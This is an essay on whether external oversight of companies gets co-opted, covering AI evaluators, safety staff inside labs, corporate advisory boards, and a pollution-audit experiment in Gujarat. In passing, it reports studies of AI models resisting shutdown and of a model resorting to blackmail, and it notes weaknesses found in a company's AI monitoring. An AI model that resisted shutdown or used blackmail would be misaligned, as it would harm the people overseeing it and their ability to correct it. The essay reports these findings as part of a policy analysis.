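Apollo's published plan assumes that regulations will require independent audits, as well as action when an audit finds something worrying. According to the essay, no such regulation exists, and its author knew of no model that an external evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted. The essay concludes that evaluators depend on laws that other people must get passed, and that they draw away the money and people needed for that work.

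It then objects that evaluations reverse the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned of extinction, so the author thinks companies should have to show that their research is safe before continuing it. Evaluations let them continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. The outsider can't certify safety either, and AISI states that its tests are not meant to designate any system as safe.

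The last part concerns independence, especially evaluators' dependence on the companies for access. METR's chief executive once said she would not describe its early work as "meaningful oversight", because confidentiality agreements left METR without formal permission to alert anyone. The author also reports that unnamed insiders said they could not criticise the companies publicly without losing access. That would be serious evidence of co-optation, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing who spoke or about which company.

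One reader replied by pointing out that regulations do exist, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and said that evaluators' work had helped to get some of them passed. Another noted that the EU's code of practice calls for external evaluation of the most serious risks. These replies weaken the claim that evaluators are waiting for laws that will never come, though requiring tests is much weaker than having the power to stop a release.

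Other replies defended the order of events. A legislature can more easily require a test if someone already knows how to run it. One commenter cited US drug regulation, where decades of weaker rules came before the 1962 law that made manufacturers prove their drugs safe and effective. The example helps both sides, since that law put the burden of proof where the essay wants it. The commenter also wrote that public outcry over a disaster made the law possible, and that technical groundwork alone would not have produced it.

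The claim that evaluations drew money and researchers away from the campaign is the hardest to test, because it depends on what donors and researchers would have done otherwise, and the essay offers no evidence on that. Some might have joined ControlAI, which the author recommends as an alternative, while others might have gone to work for the companies. The essay also argues that evaluators avoid the subject of extinction, citing searches for the word that returned no results on AISI's website, two on METR's and one on Apollo's. But it quotes METR's mission statement, which refers to a "significant risk of a global catastrophe", so METR does raise the subject, though in milder language.

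Evaluations have also embarrassed companies, as when an embedded METR researcher found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. And campaigners rely on technical tests. The essay says ControlAI now prefers to cite a report by Palisade Research, the non-profit that Ladish launched, on models resisting shutdown, and Anthropic's own finding that a model would resort to blackmail. A video about the blackmail experiment reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. So the campaign needs people who test models, though not necessarily METR or Apollo.

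One commenter worried that if an evaluator truthfully tells a minister that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe, the minister may relax and do nothing about the next model. This could happen even if the evaluator had no ties to a company, so stricter rules on independence would not help.

### Safety research inside the companies

In early 2024 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of AI companies, made a related case in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Ellen argued that safety methods could not keep pace with systems that other engineers were making larger and more complex, and that techniques for inspecting and steering a model also make it a better product. Managers facing competition can move safety staff to commercial work, and those who refuse can lose their jobs. A visible safety team also helps a company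 recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

Ellen mainly complained that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, listed jobs at these companies, including some outside safety. The organisation replied that even a non-safety job at a leading company could be the best career step for some readers. In its published advice, it also urged "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm.

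Another reply was that the company will fill the post anyway, probably with someone less worried about the risks. Beliefs spread within organisations, so a few persuasive people could change their colleagues' minds, and an engineer who raises an alarm may be harder to dismiss than someone whose job is to raise concerns. Insiders also see plans and incidents that outsiders don't, and can report them if things go badly wrong.

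This reply is strongest for one person deciding whether to take one job, but Ellen was thinking about a community. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups had publicly stopped recommending the companies, the public and other researchers would have learned something from the refusal, whoever filled the posts. Judging between the two arguments would require evidence of how often insiders changed a company's decisions and how much their presence helped it recruit and lobby.

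Ellen wrote at the time that no researcher had yet blown the whistle on one of these companies. Daniel Kokotajlo has since left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, so working at an AI company does not always silence a critic. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a real risk of many people in AI safety being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them much. He added that helping the companies is not why safety advocates are raising the alarm.

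The dispute over whether to call all this co-optation is partly about the word itself. Some scholars object that it judges activists morally in terms that have little to do with their own experience, as Guevara Fino (2025) discusses in *The inner struggle*. A researcher who joined a company to make its models safer, and still works on that, may reasonably reject the label, even if joining has weakened public opposition.

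### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Critics who stay outside may face pressure instead. Christiansen (2024), in *Four Stages of Social Movements*, lists repression and co-optation as separate causes of a movement's decline. In American AI debates, the pressure has been mostly political and legal. Political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and others in the industry call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Transformer reported that one network, Leading the Future, says it has raised $140 million.

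The legal pressure arose from Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI, which he co-founded, from restructuring as a more conventional business. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to non-profits that had criticised the company. In October of that year, NBC News reported that at least seven groups had received them.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that had supported SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said the company asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

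OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that the company had good reason to ask who was funding groups that took his side. He described subpoenas to third parties as a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them. Wanting to know whether he did would explain the requests for the groups' donor records better than the requests for their communications with legislators and reporters, although lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get.

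Both groups kept speaking out after the subpoenas. Calvin said he had not handed over his messages, and he made the dispute public in October 2025, after SB 53 had become law. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". OpenAI completed its restructuring later that month, on terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But Johnston said insurers had since refused to cover the Midas Project, which could make it harder for a small group to keep publishing criticism even if it never has to hand over a document.

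## Company advisory boards, from tobacco research to AI ethics

A company can also invite outside experts onto an advisory board, which meets from time to time to comment on the company's plans but usually can't block them. If Selznick was right about formal co-optation, these visible seats should carry little real power. Much depends on how the company sets up the board, including who picks the members, what they can see and whether they can publish.

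| Board | Who set it up and paid for it | Could members speak publicly? | Did its advice bind the company? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry's Scientific Advisory Board, 1954–1998 | Tobacco companies | Yes, though few did | No, it advised on research grants | Legal settlements closed the council it served |
| DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers, 2016–2018 | DeepMind | Yes | No | The health team moved into Google |
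| Google's external AI council, 2019 | Google | It ended too soon to matter | No | Google cancelled it after nine days |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board, 2018–2022 | Axon | Yes | No | Nine members resigned |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, from 2025 | OpenAI | Its main objection came out through the press | No | Still in place in April 2026 |
| Meta's Oversight Board, from 2020 | Meta, through a trust | Yes | On single posts, but not on policy | Has funding through 2028 |

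### The tobacco industry's scientists

By January 1954, studies linking smoking to lung cancer had begun to alarm the public. That month, seven American cigarette makers and seven other tobacco businesses and growers' groups formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how John W. Hill, the head of a public relations company, convinced the chief executives that it was better to support science than to shun it. By funding research, they could amplify the scientists who still doubted the link. The companies ran an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers announcing the committee and promising an advisory board of scientists with no stake in the cigarette business.

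The board had respected members and substantial grant money to give away. Its first chairman, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, had earlier led the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Harmon McAllister, a biochemist who joined the council's staff in 1983 and later became its scientific director, testified for the tobacco companies in a federal lawsuit. According to his written testimony, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, scientists at universities and hospitals applied for grants, the board rated the applications, and the scientific director chose among them on the board's advice. Company representatives sat on a separate board of directors, which set the yearly budget. Until 1991, every chairman of the council was a retired tobacco executive.

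McAllister testified that, as far as he knew, the company directors had involved themselves in the choice of grants only once, in 1978, when they authorised the council's lawyers to check that projects fell within its legally permitted activities. For several years afterwards, lawyers who, as he understood it, also represented one or more of the companies reviewed some of the applications. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, used confidential reports and memoranda from Brown and Williamson and other tobacco interests to examine how lawyers helped choose projects. The lawyers had no seats on the advisory board, so readers of the council's annual reports would have had little reason to consider their role.

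The companies probably gained more from the choice of research topics than from any interference with results. TobaccoTactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* reports that the committee looked for other explanations of cancer instead of studying its link to smoking. A biochemist could spend ten years on how cancer cells make proteins, publish sound papers, and never have a reason to mention cigarettes. The companies could still cite the committee as evidence that they were investigating whether smoking causes cancer, which implied that the question was still open.

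Most of the scientists did not share the companies' professed doubts. *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) surveyed researchers with council grants, and 93% "strongly believed" that smoking caused most lung-cancer deaths, according to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*. The council was spending $18 million a year on research at the time. The industry replied that it sponsored studies regardless of their results, and McAllister's testimony covered publications by its researchers that showed links to disease or addiction.

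In *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, Warner (1991) asked the 13 members of a tobacco industry advisory board whether smoking causes lung cancer. Only four replied, and all said yes. Two others had said so in their own publications. The other seven had not publicly rejected the industry's position. Their silence is weak evidence of what they thought, since some may have ignored the letter or worried about lawsuits. But a similar body of scientists in Australia had taken a strong public stand against the industry's position, so members of such a board could speak out if they chose to.

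Defenders of the grants told *Science* in 1996 (*Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*) that unconditional tobacco money was crucial support for good research, especially for young scientists who struggled to win federal grants. Critics answered that even researchers who kept their independence risked helping the industry argue that the science was in doubt. Both could be right, since the programme as a whole may have misled the public without the grants changing any scientist's findings.

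In 1998 the tobacco companies agreed to dissolve the council as they settled lawsuits with Minnesota and then with a larger group of states. No scientist or board member brought about the closure. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that a 2006 court ruling barred the companies from re-creating the council in another form. *Old ways, new means*, which examined two later research projects funded by tobacco companies, describes the closure as the loss of "a vital connection" to scientists. The council had lasted 44 years, far longer than any AI company's advisory board so far, perhaps because it caused so few problems for the companies that funded it.

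### DeepMind Health's reviewers

In February 2016, DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, started a health unit and announced a panel of Independent Reviewers. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of sudden kidney damage. Streams needed patients' records, and many people didn't want a Google company to have them.

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, personally appointed the nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel. He wrote that he wanted people who "could be angry and critical". The panel's first report (2017) describes unusually generous terms. Members signed no confidentiality agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They set their own agenda and had almost unrestricted access to DeepMind Health's work. They had £50,000 a year to hire experts without DeepMind's approval,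 and when they spent £59,315, DeepMind agreed to increase the budget. The members themselves were unpaid, as a sign of independence.

The reviewers used this money to commission a legal opinion, security tests and a study of how easily doctors could make mistakes with the app. They published the results, including some minor security weaknesses. But their first report appeared in July 2017, the same week that the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by giving patients' details to DeepMind to test the app. medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, accused the reviewers of avoiding everything DeepMind had done wrong.

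That was too harsh a description of the whole report, which did criticise DeepMind. The regulator's finding was also formally against the hospital, and the regulator agreed with the panel's lawyers that the hospital was legally in charge of the data. But medConfidential had a point about emphasis, since the reviewers praised the company for its openness and good intentions and spent much of the report on the wider problems of hospital records. The reviewers saw the danger themselves. They wrote that the public would have no reason to trust them if they looked like "uncritical cheerleaders", and also that DeepMind would not have given them such access unless it trusted them to behave responsibly.

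The second report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), records that, as a result of the first, DeepMind had dealt with the security findings, had appointed a specialist in handling health-service data, and was publishing new hospital contracts. These changes required little of the company, but patients could now look up what the hospital had agreed to.

The panel's terms had changed too. The reviewers had complained that unpaid work was unsustainable for people whose employers would not donate their time, and each would now receive £6,157 a year. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members. The company also asked for at least five working days' notice of anything the panel planned to publish outside its annual report. Each change had a sensible reason and the panel agreed to all of them, but together they gave the company more influence over the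 choice of reviewers and more warning of what they would publish.

In the 2018 report, the reviewers also asked what DeepMind's promises were worth if its owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, overrode them. DeepMind's website said that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The reviewers noted that a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud computers, and asked exactly what the promise meant. They recommended finding ways to make public commitments hold after a change of leadership or a decision by the owners, even where the law did not require it.

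Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. The panel would close. According to a news report reproduced in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, the company explained that the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity that would now become part of a global effort. The reorganisation did not in itself break any promise about patient data, but it removed the people who had been checking whether DeepMind kept those promises. Their freedom to publish gave them no way to prevent their removal.

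### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to make recommendations on subjects such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. It had eight members, and *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week* (Adams, 2019) reports that it would have met four times that year.

Google's choice of council members caused the first problems. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported that one invitee declined within a week. On 1 April thousands of Google employees circulated a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* says they objected to her comments about transgender people and immigration. On 4 April Google added a note to its original announcement,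 *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The note said that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment, and that Google would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

The council ended too early to show whether Google would have listened to it, but its short life does show that employees had influence over Google at the time. They had no official role in choosing the council, but Google needed their work and could not easily replace thousands of them. This fits Pfeffer and Salancik's theory that organisations yield to those they depend on, and Selznick's view that real power tends to work informally. The petition was hardly a defence of independence, though, because employees who can remove a council member for her political views could presumably also remove one whose findings threatened their jobs.

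### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon makes police software, body cameras and Tasers, the electric stun weapons that many police forces carry. Its AI Ethics Board had about a dozen members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. For some years it was probably the most effective board of its kind. Members who resigned said in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions, such as its choice not to put facial recognition on its body cameras.

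Axon's ethics board could see products before the public did. It spent more than a year considering a plan to mount a Taser on a drone, and a few weeks before the company's announcement a majority advised against even a pilot, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). At that stage, the proposal was for police to use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun.

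Then, in May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Shortly afterwards Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It would place them in schools and other likely targets, with cameras streaming live from the surrounding area. The board had never considered that use. Input reported that members said they had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement.

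Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the press release *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), they said Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. The company paused the project the same day. Smith said he had meant the announcement to start a conversation and that the discussion had given him "a deeper appreciation" of the issues, Fronteras Desk reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

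Given the timing, the resignations probably contributed to the pause, but Axon also faced other pressure. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, also thanked the many people who had objected on social media. (EFF disclosed that one of its lawyers had sat on the board in a personal capacity.) It described the plan as thwarted "for now". The Markup later reported that Axon had bought a maker of military drones. The purchase shows that Axon was still interested in drones after most of the board had left, though not that it had revived the Taser drone.

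### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Its eight members are researchers and other experts on how technology affects emotions and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), their role is to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for example about parental controls. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, the company wrote that it "remains accountable for the choices we make", meaning that the council cannot overrule it. The council is separate from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is to receive unredacted findings from the company's outside assessors.

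Within hours of the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the post surprised his staff and caused frustration inside the company, partly because of its timing.

The Wall Street Journal made the council's view of the plan public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which summarises the Journal's report, all eight members warned against the feature. They feared that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would almost certainly gain access. One member, citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company's own technology at one point misclassified about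 12% of underage users as adults, which gave some support to the worry about children.

OpenAI kept working on the feature, but limited the planned launch to text, without erotic images, voice or video. In early March 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely. It said that it wanted to concentrate on other products, that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part, and that the feature was still coming. The council remained in place, and in April Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety programme, described it as guiding OpenAI's work.

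It is hard to say how much the council contributed to the delay. An age check that lets in roughly one child in eight would be a reason to wait even if OpenAI had never consulted the experts, and the company also gave a commercial reason. A launch would be a better test of the council's influence. If OpenAI fixed the age checks and released the feature while the council still opposed it, the members' worry about emotional dependence would remain, and outsiders could see how much weight OpenAI gave to a unanimous objection.

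### Meta's Oversight Board and its trust

Since 2020, Meta's Oversight Board has reviewed disputed decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members. Meta has to follow the board's rulings on whether to restore or remove a particular post, unless doing so would break the law. When the board objects to the underlying rule, Meta has to reply publicly but can decline to change it.

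Meta's Oversight Board issued more than 300 policy recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta carried out about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a high share for advice the company was free to ignore. But the figure counts every recommendation equally, and it is easier for a company to agree to explain a rule more clearly than to give up a rule that matters to its business or politics.

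Meta's policy changes in January 2025 showed how little protection the board's advisory role gave. The company announced, without first asking the board for a policy opinion, that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and asked it to assess their effects on human rights. The board could still overturn decisions on individual posts under the new rules, but it could not restore the old rules.

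Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back the money it has paid in. A manager angry about a ruling therefore can't immediately cut off the members' pay. None of the other five boards had this protection. DeepMind's reviewers, for example, relied on assurances that their funding would continue.

However, a trust protects only the money already in it. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company cut funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop funding the board after that. Staff were preparing for another round of layoffs. In May 2026 the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms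 Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had added enough money to the trust to fund the board through 2028. The board did not disclose the amount, which MediaPost put at $13 million.

Platformer describes Meta as wanting to save money for AI, and nothing in its account suggests that the company was punishing the board for its rulings. But members who know that renewal is coming up have a reason to be careful even if nobody threatens them. An endowment would largely remove that reason, because its returns could fund the board. At a spending rate of 4% or 5% a year, a $30 million annual budget would require an endowment of $600 million to $750 million, which few companies would give to their own critics.

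An endowment also would not guarantee that the board has work. Platformer's sources said that Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions to it. Users can appeal to the board directly, so it would not run out of cases, but it depends on Meta to refer policy questions while they are still open. One option under discussion would let the trust create a new body to do similar work for other platforms, which would at least spread this dependence over several companies.

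### What resignation can do

Members of a board without binding powers can still press the company by threatening to resign. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that complaints are more effective when the person making them can credibly threaten to leave. A company sets up an ethics board partly to look responsible, and public resignations make it look less so.

Axon is the best example among the six. In their resignation statement, the board members told the public that the original proposal had been much narrower and that the company had gone ahead against the board's pleas. An outsider who had seen only Axon's announcement could have assumed that its ethics board approved. The reason for the resignations was also hard to dispute because nine people left together. If only one had left, the company could have attributed it to a personal disagreement or a busy schedule.

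The resignation had this effect because the members could explain it. When a board bound to secrecy resigns, the public learns only that something went wrong. For a resignation to work, the company must also care what people think. Axon sells to public bodies, whose elected officials may not want to defend a product that the company's own ethics advisers have denounced. A company whose customers were less exposed to public pressure might have accepted a week of bad publicity and carried on.

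But board members can resign in protest only once. Afterwards they no longer see product plans, and the company has no commitment to consult them. If the company appoints a new board, it chooses the members, and people who take the last board's treatment as a warning are the most likely to refuse, so the new board may be milder. The former members can still campaign, but they have no more inside knowledge than other critics. When Axon bought a drone maker in 2023, the nine people who had already left its board could not resign over the purchase.

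This gives a conscientious member a reason to save the threat of resignation for something worse. The reasoning is sound for any single decision, but it can justify staying forever. Each member of the tobacco board could have told themselves that good research would suffer if they left, and the board continued until lawsuits closed the council. Members could partly avoid this by agreeing in advance what would make them resign, such as a launch without the consultation the company had promised them. They would then be less likely to relax their limits each time the company approached them.

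Resigning also gives board members no leverage over a company that no longer wants the board. DeepMind's reviewers warned about the company's owner in June 2018. They could have resigned in protest when that owner absorbed the health unit in November, but the company was already closing the panel. Members of OpenAI's council, by contrast, objected unanimously to a product that the company has delayed but not abandoned. Anyone who resigned during the delay would give up the chance to argue about the age checks or the launch itself.

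## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and credit rating agencies paid by those they rate

The companies behind those boards chose most of their own advisers and paid for the boards. Nobody ran the same board on different terms, so it is hard to tell how much the choice or the money mattered. Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues ran a similar comparison with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they changed how auditors got their work and pay at a random half of the factories they studied, then sent a second team to measure the pollution again.

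### How factories bought their audits

In 1995 farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie is a research funder that helped pay for the experiment.) In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

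The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. No auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any auditor who filed a false report. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

The low price of audits was a sign that these rules were not working. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that stayed in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then argued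 in court that the audits should be scrapped because the regulator did not act on them, but it lost.

### The design of the experiment

The sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that needed an audit by a private firm. A lottery put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the readings in the same places and with the same methods, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but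 not which readings the colleges would repeat.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged these scores separately over six measures of water pollution and three of air pollution, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored zero, and one who reported too little pollution had a negative score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

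### How a reading over the limit becomes a pass

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Suppose a plant's true level was 165. Under the old system, an auditor who reported 165 could expect the plant to hire someone else the next year, and other plants might hear that the auditor was strict. If the auditor reported 142 instead, the plant passed, the auditor kept the client, and no one was likely to measure again. An auditor who reported 142 without visiting the chimney also saved the cost of taking a measurement.

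Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a college team will repeat the reading. The team might find 160. One gap of that size proves little, because emissions vary from day to day. But if the auditor files one false reading at each of ten plants, the chance that the colleges will repeat none of them is only about 11% (0.8^10). The false readings also all favour the plant, whereas honest errors would fall on both sides of the true figure.

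If the false readings moved the auditor from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter, the auditor would lose 17,500 rupees per audit, or 175,000 over the ten plants. The plants would together have to offer more than that to make lying worthwhile. They would also have less to offer than before, since a plant that doesn't choose its auditor can't promise to rehire it.

### What the auditors and the plants did

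At the plants still under the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the 150-milligram limit for particulate matter, while 59% of the back-check readings did. Among the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

The back-checks didn't bunch where the auditors' readings did. They would have if the bunching had an innocent cause, such as plants saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to pass, or the government setting the limit at a level that most plants already met. Over all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes.

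The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the reform can't have worked only by attracting more honest auditors. This is unusually good evidence that the terms of the work can change what the same evaluator reports.

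The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports this as a 28% fall in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution could have been chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly those far above the limits. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases in which a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases in which a plant exceeded ten times the limit.

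The finding that emissions fell is less secure than the finding on reporting, because part of the estimated fall comes from a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank by nearly half, though they gave reasons to think the high readings were genuine. They also estimated benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but called those numbers far from definitive.

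### What the experiment can't separate

The plants under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Its sample was too small to test them separately. The economists also argued that some of the changes would do little alone. Without back-checks, auditors could keep a higher fee as profit. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would fail if the fee was too low to cover the cost of taking any measurements.

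There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at plants under these rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, while reports under the old rules stayed flat. That suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise it, and something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a back-check at one of their clients in that group, which suggests that surprise checks have an effect of their own.

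The study paid for the central pool, so the experiment did not test a pool funded by the plants themselves. Such a pool, like the common fund proposed for AI evaluators, would still leave auditors dependent on the industry as a whole. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors in the longer run.

The blog gulzar05 (2015) called the result obvious and questioned whether anyone needed a long, expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors whom the polluters choose and pay. It also called the old system a straw man and said that some Indian states already used random, independent audits for small building works such as schools. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of whether payment matters at all. But the size of the effect was less obvious beforehand,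 as was how differently the same firms would behave under two sets of rules. The old system was also hardly a straw man, since Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its auditor directly. The blog did credit the study with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the regulator.

### What Gujarat and India adopted

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent, which came only in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits each plant, and the plants pay a fixed fee.

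J-PAL says the regulator adopted the tested reforms, but 3ie found that on-site back-checks were still missing in 2019. Officials were reading the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggested that the reason might be a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The state government had abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018, although the regulator's workload had grown several times over in the previous decade.

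| | Experiment, 2009–2010 | Gujarat after 2015 | India's national rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random | Random, by software | Random |
| Fee | Fixed, from a pool raised for the study | Fixed, paid by the plant | Left to government guidelines |
| Back-checks | 20% of readings | None on site as of 2019 | Not among the listed duties of the agency that monitors auditors |
| Pay for accuracy | In the second year | Not part of the reform | Left to government guidelines |

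The figures on staff come from CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter in a 2022 report by India's national auditor, which had no part in the experiment. The national auditor examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that some of their air readings did not match those from the regulator's inspections or from automatic monitors. The public could not see the reports. The national auditor concluded that missing data and secrecy defeated "the very purpose" of the scheme. The state replied that there was room for improvement and that it would consider publishing the reports. The reports mostly covered large sites such as power stations and refineries, unlike the smaller plants in the experiment, and a mismatch does not show which reading was wrong. These findings therefore cannot establish whether false passes returned, though a working system of back-checks would have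 allowed the regulator to find out.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of the scheme but changed nothing, partly because they had no existing system of auditors and no court order behind them. As of 2019 they still relied on plants to certify themselves. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from working for anyone in whom they have a financial interest. If an auditor and a government inspector disagree, the inspector's report prevails. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the developer) among an auditor's functions, and it is unclear how that fits with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticised gaps in transparency and in the division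 of authority. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the environment minister was presenting the audits as a way to curb illegal mining.

Random assignment was adopted most widely, perhaps because it costs little once the software exists. Back-checks need trained people to visit plants every year, and the results can embarrass both the auditors and the regulator that certified them.

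### Standard and Poor's begins charging issuers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Companies and governments borrow by issuing bonds, and a higher rating usually lets them pay less interest. At first, the agencies sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie's summary of their paper *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011). During those four years, the two largest agencies often rated the same bond, with the issuer paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

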